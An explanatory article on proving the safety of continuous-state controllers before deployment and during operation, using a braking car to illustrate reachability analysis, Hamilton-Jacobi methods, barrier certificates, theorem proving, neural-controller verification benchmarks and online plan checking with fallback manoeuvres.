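# Verifying the safety of continuous-state controllers before deployment and during operation, under environmental uncertainty

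## What does it mean to verify a controller, and what do "offline" and "online" refer to?

Verifying a controller means proving mathematically that the machine it controls will never enter a state its designers have ruled out. The machine may be a car, a drone or an insulin pump, and the controller is the rule, written by hand or learned from data, that turns measurements into actions. Industry still relies mostly on simulation and testing to find faults. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, trace automatic proof, or model checking, to the early 1980s, when it dealt with systems that jump between discrete states. Its extension to continuous motion became more common in the 1990s.

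Engineers can carry out the proof before the machine goes into service (offline verification), or the machine's own computer can check its decisions during operation (online verification). Both start from the same description of the problem.

### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle. The gap g to the obstacle, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second, describe the car well enough, and together they form the state x = (g, v). The state is continuous because both can take any real value in a range. The action u is the acceleration that the controller commands, which is negative for braking. Controllers of this kind usually have layers. A planner proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds, such as slowing down and stopping two metres short of the obstacle, and a lower layer computes the commands to follow it.

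The car will not decelerate exactly as commanded, because the road may be wet or the brakes worn. Verification gathers such influences into a disturbance d and assumes that d always lies in a stated set D. The model of the dynamics then has the form

x' = f(x, u, d),

where x' is the rate at which the state changes. For the car, as long as it is moving, this amounts to g' = −v and v' = u + d. If D is the interval from −1 to 1, the real deceleration may differ from the commanded one by up to 1 m/s² either way. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, count wind, motor wear and sensor noise as disturbances, and also any error in f itself, so D has to hold the engineers' ignorance as well as the weather.

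The specification names a set F of failure states that the system must never enter. Here F contains every state with g ≤ 0. Write X₀ for the set of allowed starting states and T for the length of time that matters, and let the controller choose u from x. The safety claim is then:

for every starting state in X₀, every disturbance signal with values in D, and every time t from 0 to T, the state x(t) lies outside F.

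"Every disturbance signal" is a strong requirement because d may change at any instant in whatever way does the most harm. T can be infinite, which Hsu and colleagues prefer because a mission usually outlasts the robot's planning horizon. For a car braking to a halt before a fixed obstacle, a T of a few seconds is enough.

A state outside F can still be unsafe. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 5 m from the obstacle, hasn't crashed yet, but ordinary brakes can't stop it in time. Such a state belongs to the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

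### Reachable sets and simulations

The claim covers infinitely many runs, so verification methods usually compute with sets of states. The forward reachable set at time t contains every state the system can reach at that time from any starting state in X₀ under any disturbance in D. If this set does not intersect F at any time from 0 to T, the claim is true.

Suppose the car starts with a gap of 50 to 52 m and a speed of 19 to 20 m/s, and the controller commands steady braking at 6 m/s². Because of the disturbance, the actual braking can be anywhere from 5 to 7 m/s². After one second, the speed is between 12 and 15 m/s and the gap is between 32.5 and 36.5 m. Plotted as gap against speed, these ranges form a rectangle that contains every state the car can reach at that time, along with some it cannot. For example, the car cannot have a gap of 32.5 m and a speed of 12 m/s, because the shortest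 gap requires the fastest start and the weakest braking, which leave the car at 15 m/s.

The rectangle is an over-approximation, a set that is easier to compute than the true reachable set and certain to contain it. Verification tools nearly always use one. According to *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), exact reachable sets can be computed only in rare special cases. Althoff and colleagues add that for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a given state is reachable.

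Over-approximation is acceptable because it errs in only one direction. If the larger set misses F, the true set inside it does too, so the method is sound, meaning that it never approves a system that violates the specification in the model. If the larger set touches F, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain no states that the system can reach. A sound method that rejects safe behaviour is called conservative. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, show both outcomes for two versions of an insulin-dosing algorithm. For one version, the computed set proves that the modelled patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, the analysis cannot establish the bound, which leaves open whether any patient in the model would exceed it.

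Running the model many times, instead of computing with sets, can miss failures. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system with three continuous variables and four modes of behaviour. Out of 5,000 runs with random starting states, only 6 reached one particular mode. If the failure states had been in that mode, a batch of 300 runs would probably have missed them. They have also encountered more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

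Simulating more runs makes finding a failure more likely, but it cannot cover every case. Between any two starting speeds there are infinitely many others, and a disturbance that varies over time can follow a pattern that a random sampler will practically never draw. One simulated crash refutes the safety claim about the model, but even many safe runs cannot prove it unless the engineer also has a bound on how far neighbouring runs can drift apart. Some methods in the survey by Althoff and colleagues supply that bound. They surround each simulated trajectory with a neighbourhood and cover the whole reachable set with finitely many of these. The simulations then contribute to a proof because the bound extends their results to runs that were not simulated.

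### What offline and online verification each have to settle

Offline verification checks the safety claim for every starting state in X₀, every disturbance in D and, where the specification requires it, every environment in a stated range, such as all positions of the obstacle. It must finish before deployment but can otherwise take as long as the project allows. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) gives two reasons for working offline: the proof can cover all of the uncountably many states, and it can start from a high-level model during design, when changes are still cheap. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes weaker, statistical offline methods that give guarantees for a fraction 1 − δ of the system's behaviours, so with δ = 0.001, one run in a thousand may still fail.

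Online verification has fewer possibilities to cover than offline verification. Once the car has measured its state, say 47 m and 18 m/s, the starting set shrinks to that point plus the measurement error, and the environment shrinks to what the sensors show. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about future disturbances. But the check has to finish before the car acts. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) gives 0.03 seconds as the default control step in Autoware, an open-source driving platform. A car at 20 m/s covers 60 cm in that time. A check that runs only when the planner proposes a new trajectory may have longer, but it still has to finish while the car is moving.

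Hinrichs, Sistla and Zuck's *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest* describes the choice between model checking and runtime verification as a trade-off between completeness and applicability. Model checking examines the entire state space, but many systems are too large for it. Runtime verification suits most systems but covers only the states that a particular execution visits.

"Offline" also has a second meaning. People who build monitors use it to describe analyzing recorded logs after a run, and Ishii uses it this way. This analysis can find violations in completed runs, but it can't prove that future runs will be safe.

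### Three things called online verification

Many authors use "online verification" and "runtime verification" interchangeably. Either term can refer to monitoring the execution so far, checking a proposed plan, or recomputing a safe set. These computations can provide quite different guarantees.

A monitor reads a finite stretch of a system's behaviour and outputs true, false or inconclusive. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives an example in which a system emits the signal p for an unknown number of steps, then either r or e once, then p for ever. The signal e marks an error, and the property to check is that no error ever occurs. While the monitor has received only p, the verdict is inconclusive because either r or e could still follow. The verdict becomes true after r and false after e.

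The monitor can output "true" here only because, in its model, no error can follow r. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) explains that without such knowledge, the only verdict a monitor for a safety property can reach is violation. The verdict "true" would require every possible continuation to be safe, and a car that has not crashed so far could always crash later.

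For the braking car this is a serious limitation. A monitor that checks only for g ≤ 0 is inconclusive at 50 m, 5 m and 5 cm, and then reports the collision when it happens. With a model of the brakes, it could output "false" sooner, since every continuation from 5 m at 20 m/s ends in F, but that is still too late to prevent the collision. Lindemann and colleagues describe predictive monitors that forecast the system's behaviour to reach a verdict earlier, and a warning is useful only if it comes while the car can still stop.

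*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, contrasts monitors that observe the executed trajectory with systems that check the planned trajectory against the rules and reject it before execution if it breaks them. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines one such test. The candidate trajectory follows the proposed controller for a set time and then switches to a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. It passes if it stays within the permitted states throughout and ends in a set of states that the fallback never leaves. For the car, that could mean half a second of the plan, then full braking, then standstill with g still above zero.

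Passing this test shows only that the one trajectory checked is safe, not that braking would keep the car safe if it started in any other state. In its simplest form, the test also assumes a perfectly accurate model. If there is a disturbance, the check has to cover the plan's whole reachable set instead of a single trajectory.

Plan checks are often part of a safety filter, a component that lets the controller's action through if it is safe and otherwise replaces it. Hsu and colleagues point out that engineers can design such a filter without knowing the task, so they can design the rest of the controller mainly for performance.

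Recomputing a safe set is the most ambitious of the three. The aim is to find all the states from which some controller can keep the car out of F against every disturbance, given the surroundings as the sensors now show them. When a new obstacle comes into view, F changes, which may change whether each nearby state is safe. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, judges that the standard method requires too much computation to repeat online for every newly observed environment. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) updates a safe set in real time, which is consistent with Derajić's judgment because the set is a conservative approximation. The framework treats all space that the sensors have not yet covered as an obstacle, so the set is small at first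 and grows as the vehicle explores.

### The condition attached to every result

These offline and online results are all theorems about the model x' = f(x, u, d) with d in D. If ice reduces the real deceleration below anything D allows, the proof no longer applies. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model". Online checks have similar conditions. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that verifies driving decisions proposed by a large language model, guarantees freedom from collision only while other road users behave consistently with the assumed traffic rules and models.

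Hsu and colleagues say that a guarantee establishes the conditions under which a system will avoid a specified class of failure. In automated driving, these conditions form the operational design domain, which may restrict the roads, the weather and the time of day. Critics sometimes object that verification promises absolute safety, which nobody can deliver, but Hsu and colleagues call this a misinterpretation.

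Making D large enough to remove the condition would also rule out any useful safety claim. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case, a model in which the disturbance alone determines the next state. This model fits any recorded history, but it also allows the car to appear inside the obstacle at the next step. D has to be large enough to contain the disturbances that actually occur and small enough that safety can still be proved. Engineers need recordings of the real system to check whether D is large enough. Althoff and colleagues describe conformance checking, which tests whether the model's reachable sets contain every recorded behaviour. Whether they also contain behaviour that was not recorded remains a matter of judgement.

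Hinrichs and colleagues express the dependence in logic. Engineers prove "if α then β" offline, where α is the assumptions and β is the property that matters, and monitor α at run time. Ishii's work on Autoware applies this pattern to route-following rather than to obstacles. The offline part is a machine-checked proof about an abstract vehicle heading for a waypoint, which is a target position and speed on its route. The proof shows that if the vehicle's steering and acceleration meet certain conditions at each step, it stays within a margin of its path and arrives within a tolerance of the target speed.

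Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in two simulators and checked the logs for those conditions. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, 83.9 per cent of the analysed stretches in the simpler simulator met every condition and reached the waypoint, compared with 77.3 per cent in the more detailed one. At every tolerance tested, every stretch that met the conditions reached the waypoint. The percentages exclude 7 tasks in the simpler simulator and 19 in the more detailed one that produced no logs because planning or control failed.

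The theorem therefore did not cover about one stretch in six in the simpler simulator and more than one in five in the other. One cause was that the model capped acceleration at 1.5 m/s² in either direction, while the logs contain values up to 2.5 m/s². A few of these stretches still reached the waypoint, but the proof did not guarantee that they would.

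## How is a controller proved safe before deployment?

For the braking car the proof takes a few lines. The general methods extend its idea to systems that nobody can solve by hand.

### The braking distance

Let a be the strongest braking that the controller can command. From here on, let D be a number, the largest size the disturbance can reach, and assume that it is smaller than a. The worst disturbance weakens the brakes by the full D for the whole stop. The car loses speed at the rate a − D and stops after v/(a − D) seconds. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers

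v²/(2(a − D)).

Under any other disturbance, the car is never faster than in the worst case, so it stops no later and travels no farther. If the gap to the obstacle is larger than the worst-case stopping distance, full braking always stops the car in time. At v = 20 m/s, with a = 8 m/s² and D = 1 m/s², that distance is 400/14, or 28.6 m. Without a disturbance it would be 400/16, or 25 m.

If the gap g is at most v²/(2(a − D)), the worst disturbance causes a collision even under full braking, and no other command would help because this car cannot steer. These states are therefore exactly the backward reachable tube for an unlimited horizon.

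The derivation was easy because the worst disturbance was obvious and the equations of motion were simple enough to integrate. Neither is true of a car that can swerve or a drone in gusting wind.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the same boundary for general nonlinear systems. It treats safety as a game in which the controller acts to keep the state out of F and the disturbance acts to force it in. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the disturbance may respond to the controller's choice at each instant but not to its future choices. Wind does not react to a drone's motors, but the guarantee has to cover every possible gust, including the worst one for the action chosen.

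The score of the game is the smallest distance to F during the run. Let ℓ(x) be the signed distance to F, which is positive outside F and negative inside it. For the car, ℓ(x) is just the gap g. The value function V(x, t) is the score when the system starts from x at time t and both sides play as well as possible:

V(x, t) = inf over d, sup over u, of the smallest ℓ(x(s)) for s from t to T.

The controller picks u to maximize the score, and the worst-case disturbance d minimizes it. The score uses the smallest distance during the run rather than the distance at time T, so it also records a collision halfway through.

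To compute V, engineers solve a differential equation backwards from the horizon. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, gives it as

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x),

where H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves, so H is the highest rate the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. The second term keeps V from exceeding ℓ, the current distance to F, because the smallest distance over the run cannot be larger than the distance now. Where V is below ℓ, the closest approach to F is still to come and the first term must be zero, so V stays constant along the run if the controller and the disturbance both act optimally.

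The braking formula solves this equation. With an unlimited horizon, V does not depend on t, and the formula gives V = g − v²/(2(a − D)), the gap left after braking to a stop under the worst disturbance. Its rate of change is −v − v(u + d)/(a − D). The controller maximises this with u = −a and the disturbance minimises it with d = D, so H = −v + v = 0. The other term, ℓ − V, is the braking distance, which is never negative. The smaller of the two terms is therefore zero, as the equation requires.

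The sign of V shows whether a state is safe. At 40 m and 20 m/s, V is 11.4 m, so some controller can keep the car safe against every allowed disturbance. At 20 m and the same speed, V is −8.6 m, so the state is in the backward reachable tube. At the boundary, where V = 0, only the best action keeps the car safe. The calculation also gives that action, which is the u that attains the maximum in H. According to *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026), no other certificate is less conservative, because every set of states in which a controller can safely stay forever lies inside the set that V identifies.

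Few systems have a formula for V, so solvers approximate it on a grid of states. Borquez used about 5.1 million grid points for a robot with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. Each added variable multiplies the number of points. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, write that offline computation usually takes minutes to hours per case, although their own solver handles a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor.

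The method needs a model, bounds on the action and the disturbance, and a description of F. It does not need a controller, because it proves that a safe one exists. A negative value means that, in the model, no controller can guarantee safety from that state. The result is less certain close to V = 0, because the value computed on a given grid may be too high or too low, although it approaches the true value as the grid is refined. To check a particular controller, engineers replace the maximum over u with that controller's action.

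The equation also assumes that the controller can react at any instant, but real controllers act at intervals. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 28.7 m from the obstacle, just outside the tube, and its controller holds that speed for another 0.1 s. The gap shrinks to 26.7 m, but the car still needs 28.6 m to stop. To prevent this, Borquez computes a second, larger tube containing every state from which the system could enter the first within one control interval, and starts the safe action at the edge of the larger tube.

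### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that a given controller is safe without computing its trajectories. It is a function B of the state whose zero level separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. *BarrierBench* (2025), which tests how well large language models find such functions, credits the theorem behind them to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004). With a disturbance included, the conditions for a controller π are:

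1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state in X₀.
2. B(x) < 0 for every failure state in F.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x), d) > 0 for every allowed d.

For the system to get from X₀ to F, B would have to pass through zero and become negative. The third condition rules this out because B is increasing wherever B = 0.

For the car under full braking, let B = g − v²/14 − 0.1, which is the earlier value function minus a 10 cm margin. If the car starts with at least 10 cm more than its braking distance, B starts at zero or above. At the obstacle, B is at most −0.1. In between, B changes at the rate v(1 − d)/7, which is never negative because d is at most 1. The rate can be zero, which the third condition strictly forbids, but a function that never decreases still cannot fall from zero to a negative value. These three checks cover every starting state and every disturbance signal.

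Finding B is the difficult part. Bansal and colleagues mention searches based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, and many recent papers train a neural network to serve as B. Training yields only a candidate, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) stresses that it must still be verified. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, have no derivative at their kinks, so the third condition does not apply to them directly. Some methods bound the possible derivatives instead, but these methods can reject a valid certificate.

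*Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) describes a barrier certificate as a sufficient condition for safety, so failing to find one does not show that the controller is unsafe. If a state violates one of the certificate's conditions, that candidate is wrong, but another might work.

Engineers can also use the idea before they have chosen a controller, by looking for a control barrier function h. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a function for which, at every state in the safe set, some action keeps the rate of change of h at or above −γh, for a fixed positive γ. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. According to the paper, valid functions are hard to design for complex systems. The obvious choice, the gap g, fails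 even for the car, because its rate of change is −v whatever the brakes do. At a gap of 5 m and a speed of 20 m/s, with γ = 1, the rate must be at least −5 m/s, but it is −20 m/s. A useful h has to subtract the braking distance from the gap.

### Theorem proving

A theorem prover accepts a logical argument, whether written by a person or found by a search procedure, only if every step follows from the rules. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* uses the prover KeYmaera X. The prover's language, differential dynamic logic, describes hybrid systems, which combine the discrete steps of a program with continuous motion.

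The paper's introductory example is a robot that can set its speed directly. At most τ seconds pass between control decisions. If the gap is at least τV, where V is now the robot's top speed, the controller may choose any speed from 0 to V. Otherwise it must choose 0. The theorem is that if the gap is nonnegative at the start, it is nonnegative after any number of decisions.

The proof needs a loop invariant, a property that every cycle preserves. Here g ≥ 0 is enough. A robot that stops keeps its gap, and one that moves starts the cycle with a gap of at least τV and loses at most τV.

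The braking car needs a stronger invariant, since g ≥ 0 also holds for a car that is already too close to stop. The gap has to exceed the braking distance at the end of every cycle. Suppose the controller wants to accelerate at A for one cycle. With the disturbance helping, the car may reach v + (A + D)τ, and it must still be able to stop from there. So the controller may accelerate only if

g > vτ + (A + D)τ²/2 + (v + (A + D)τ)²/(2(a − D)).

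With A = 2 m/s², τ = 0.1 s and the earlier numbers, this comes to about 31.5 m. The extra 2.9 m covers the delay before the car can react, because this proof, unlike the continuous-time calculation, accounts for the controller acting only at intervals.

Because the argument uses symbols, it holds for every car with a > D, not just one with a = 8. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* gives this generality and guarantees over unlimited time and space as the main strengths of theorem proving, and says that reachability analysis is usually more automated. The researchers built their proofs interactively, but had to do so only once for the whole class of robots that the model describes. They also proved that their robot can always go on to reach its waypoint, because a robot that never moves satisfies any collision theorem.

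The prover needs the system and the controller's rules written as a hybrid program, and a person usually has to supply an invariant. When a proof gets stuck, the invariant may be too weak, the model may lack an assumption, or the controller may be unsafe. The unfinished proof does not show which of these is the cause, but the step the prover could not complete is often a good place to look.

### Controllers that contain a neural network

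A neural network with hundreds of units offers no short rule to reason about. Most tools for such controllers therefore compute forward reachable sets for the closed loop, meaning the network and the machine together. They repeat four steps:

1. Enclose the possible current states in a simple set, such as a box.
2. Bound the actions that the network can output for any state in that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the machine can pass through before the next control decision.
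4. Check that this enclosure misses F, then start again from the states at its end.

Suppose the car has a gap of 40 to 41 m and a speed of 19.5 to 20 m/s, and the tool finds that the network commands braking of between 6 and 8 m/s² for all states in these ranges. The disturbance widens the braking range to between 5 and 9 m/s². After 0.1 s, the gap is between 38.0 and 39.1 m and the speed is between 18.6 and 19.5 m/s, so the width of the speed range has grown from 0.5 to 0.9 m/s. Some of this growth may not be real. The network may brake harder at higher speeds, but a tool that keeps only separate ranges for speed and braking must include the case where the fastest car brakes least. Tools limit such errors by recording how state and action depend on each other, or by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces.

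If all the enclosures miss F up to the horizon, the controller is safe for that long. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) also describes how to prove safety for unlimited time. If the set at one step lies entirely inside the set at the step before, later steps cannot add new states. If an enclosure touches F, the result is unknown until the tool either tightens the enclosure or finds a real trajectory into F.

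The yearly ARCH-COMP competition shows what current tools can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the July 2026 results for neural-network controllers, comparing four tools on twelve problems using the same hardware. The table shows selected results for three of the tools. The horizon is the duration of the motion examined, and the other times are computing times.

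| Problem | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
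| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violation, 6.8 s | violation, 6.1 s | violation, 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | no result listed | unknown |

The cruise-control problem is the most similar to the braking car. In it, the car ahead suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that for the next 5 s, the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 s.

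The number of state variables does not predict the difficulty of a proof very well. CORA verified the twelve-variable quadrotor in 33 s, but no tool, including CORA, has solved the four-variable docking problem, in which a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification. The starting set probably adds to it, because at the corner nearest the target the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach proves the property if the starting velocities are half as large.

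The size of the starting set matters for the quadrotor too. CROWN-Reach proved the property by cutting the set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide in each direction, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct across the whole set.

The two navigation rows differ only in the network's training method. Set-based training adjusts the weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points, and it cut CORA's verification time from nearly seven minutes to about two seconds. This seems to me the most useful result in the table, because it lets designers make a controller easier to verify while they train it.

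Even the successes are modest, because none of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. Whether a controller passes also depends on how it is modelled. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously rather than at intervals, and this assumption makes a single-pendulum controller violate its specification, although the other three tools had proved it correct.

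### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, Kresse and colleagues' program, ReachECO, uses the failed analysis to work out where the controller has to change. Retraining the network would change its behaviour everywhere and might cause new failures, while replacing only the last action before the failure may be too late.

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each, so it never has to approximate a network's output. It first computes reachable sets forwards. When one leads into F, it tries other actions at that step and follows their consequences. If none is safe, it goes back a step and tries again with a longer look ahead. It can also record states from which no available action avoids failure, which gradually builds up part of the backward reachable tube. A solver then looks for one action per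 cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, and ReachECO verifies the changed controller from the earliest step the change affects.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the program always finishes and that any controller it returns as verified is safe in the model. If it returns "unknown", it found no repair with the actions it tried and the over-approximations it used, so a safe controller may still exist.

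Researchers tested ReachECO on three problems. In the first, a car closes in on another that moves at constant speed. Before repair, five trained controllers each crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. Given only the definition of a collision and full braking as the alternative action, ReachECO took 19 s on average to repair the controllers and verify them as collision-free for unlimited time, from starting gaps of up to 100 m. The changes clustered around the braking-distance curve, which the program had not been given. Further training with a reward for keeping clear of the other car never produced a controller that avoided every collision.

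The second problem is a version of spacecraft docking. ReachECO verified three controllers from a larger starting region than the competition's through to docking, which took more than 850 one-second steps. The runs took between 15 and 65 minutes. One controller needed no changes, one needed changes in 5 cells and one in 3,309, less than a thousandth of one per cent of all cells. Kresse and colleagues trained their own cell-based controllers and did not verify the competition's network, so they did not solve the competition problem. Their result does suggest that much of the difficulty lies in that network rather than in the physics of docking.

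In the third problem, a simulated car steers around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and verified the result in 42 s. Simulated runs almost never visit some of those cells, so the possible collision may be a rare fault or an artefact of over-approximation, and Kresse and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

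These results come from idealised models. None of the three models includes a disturbance, and the cars in the first problem can change their relative speed by 100 m/s every second, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. At 20 m/s, their braking distance is 2 m.

### The case for proving safety in advance

Advocates of offline proof argue first that it finds faults before anyone is at risk. In the steering example, a team might well have put the controller on the road because its simulations were clean. The analysis found a possible fault before that could happen, and the repair took little effort even if the fault was not real.

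Another argument for proving safety before deployment is that a finished proof requires no further work while the machine is running. Kresse and colleagues note that a repaired controller needs neither safety reasoning during operation nor a separate backup controller. For the car-following problem, the repair added between about 130 and 210 small lookup tables to the controller's circuit, and these can run largely in parallel with the rest of the circuit. A Hamilton-Jacobi value function likewise becomes a stored table that the controller reads.

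Because the proof is done before deployment, it can take as long as necessary. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to verify five seconds of quadrotor flight, which would be far too slow to do in the air.

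## How is a planner verified while it runs?

A moving car's onboard computer has a fraction of a second to prove that each new plan is safe from the car's current state.

### One cycle

Most of the systems described here are for cars, and they repeat roughly the same steps:

1. The car measures its own position and speed and those of the road users around it, each with an error bound.
2. The planner proposes a trajectory, and the system attaches a fallback manoeuvre to it, usually braking to a stop.
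3. For each short interval of time until the stop, the computer encloses every position the car may occupy. It does the same for the other road users, allowing every movement that physics and the traffic rules permit.
4. It tests whether the car's set overlaps any of the others, and whether it extends beyond the road.
5. If neither happens, the new plan replaces the old one. Otherwise the car keeps the old plan, which passed an earlier check and has its own fallback manoeuvre.

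The third step computes a reachable set from the car's dynamics, so the set is wider for a hard swerve than for slow driving through a narrow gap. Althoff and Dolan (2014) explain in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* why this works better than the simpler method of drawing a margin of fixed width around the planned path. A car can end up more than a metre from its planned path in a hard swerve, but it follows the path closely at low speed. A fixed margin wide enough for the swerve would therefore also forbid the car to creep through a narrow gap between parked vehicles.

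Even a car that has stopped safely can be hit from behind, so the guarantee is only that the car will not cause a collision as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls this legal safety.

### How short checks give a lasting guarantee

Each check covers only a few seconds of driving. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2020) extends the safety guarantee to unlimited time by induction.

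The car starts at a standstill in a place where it is allowed to stay, and it stays there until a plan passes the check. At each later decision, the car switches to a new plan only if that plan has passed. Otherwise it continues with the old plan, which has already passed and includes a fallback manoeuvre. So in every cycle, the car is either still at its starting place or following a plan that has passed.

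This works even with a poor planner. Suppose the braking car travels at 20 m/s, its speed controller holds that speed exactly until braking begins, and each check takes 0.5 s. The car needs at most 28.6 m to stop. Its planner is faulty and always proposes continuing at 20 m/s.

When the gap is 50 m, the computer starts checking a plan that will take effect 0.5 s later, at 40 m. The plan is to cruise for another 0.5 s, to 30 m, and then brake. In the worst case the car stops 1.4 m short of the obstacle, so the plan passes. At 40 m the car switches to this plan, and the computer starts checking the next one, which would have the car cruise until the gap is 20 m. The car could not stop in time from there, so the second plan fails. Although the planner never reacted to the obstacle, the car keeps following the first plan, brakes at 30 m, and stops at least 1.4 m short.

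The induction depends on the real car and the other road users staying inside the sets the computer used. If they do, a plan that passed a second ago is still safe, because the check already allowed for everything that has happened since. The car must also be able to carry out the fallback manoeuvre if its main computer fails. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff, 2019) describes a design that keeps the last accepted plan in a separate, redundant memory for this purpose.

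Finally, the fallback manoeuvre has to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Standing still in the middle of a junction may not qualify. In flowing traffic, on the other hand, the plan need not include a complete stop. Pek and Althoff also accept a plan that ends far enough behind the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle can brake at least as hard as the car, the required distance is

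v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vδ,

where v and a are the car's speed and strongest braking, w and b are those of the vehicle ahead, and δ is the car's reaction time. With a = 8 m/s² and δ = 0.3 s, a car at 20 m/s has to keep 31 m from a stationary obstacle, but only 6 m from a vehicle with the same speed and brakes.

Swerving into a free lane is another possible fallback manoeuvre. Pek and Althoff assume a sideways movement of 3.5 m at up to 8 m/s², which takes 0.94 s, plus 0.3 s for the steering to react. At 20 m/s the car covers 24.7 m in that time, so it can start swerving about 6 m later than it would have to start braking. At 10 m/s it would have to start swerving earlier than braking, because swerving takes 12.4 m and braking takes 9.3 m.

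Some aircraft have to keep moving to stay in the air, so Althoff, Althoff and Scherer (2015), in *Online Safety Verification of Trajectories for Unmanned Flight*, use circling as the fallback instead of stopping. They simulated a helicopter travelling at 50 m/s that can turn, slow down and circle with a radius of 176 m. Before the flight, they computed the helicopter's reachable set under wind and sensor noise, turn after turn, until the set at one moment lay entirely inside the states already covered. From then on, the helicopter can circle safely indefinitely if the space is free.

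This computation takes three to five times as long as the manoeuvre, which can last 70 s. During the flight, the computer only has to confirm that the current plan ends in a state from which the stored manoeuvre may begin, and that the manoeuvre fits into space the sensors have found to be empty. Verifying the plan itself is harder. The plan covers the next 2 to 4 s, and checking it takes about 80 per cent of that time.

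### The deadline

The car keeps moving while a new plan is being checked, so Althoff and Dolan make each new plan branch off from the old one at the point the car will have reached when the check is due to finish.

Checking a plan while the car is driving only works if the engineers know in advance how long the check can take. In Althoff and Dolan's method, the longest possible time is proportional to the length of the plan. They gave up some accuracy to keep this time predictable. Their program replaces the car's equations of motion with simpler linear ones and assumes a bound on the error at each step. If the bound turns out to be too small, the program stops and reports the plan as unsafe, because enlarging the bound and trying again could take an unpredictable amount of time.

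If the verifier finishes after the car has passed the point where the new plan was supposed to begin, the system has to reject the plan, even if the result is favourable.

At 20 m/s, a car moves 2 m during every 0.1 s of checking. The gap needed in the braking example includes this distance twice, because the car moves 2 m while the computer checks a plan and another 2 m before the next answer can arrive. With checks of 0.5 s, a plan to continue at 20 m/s passes only if the check starts at a gap of more than 48.6 m, while with checks of 0.1 s, 32.6 m is enough. Slow checks force the car to brake earlier but do not make it less safe.

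### The first vehicle tests

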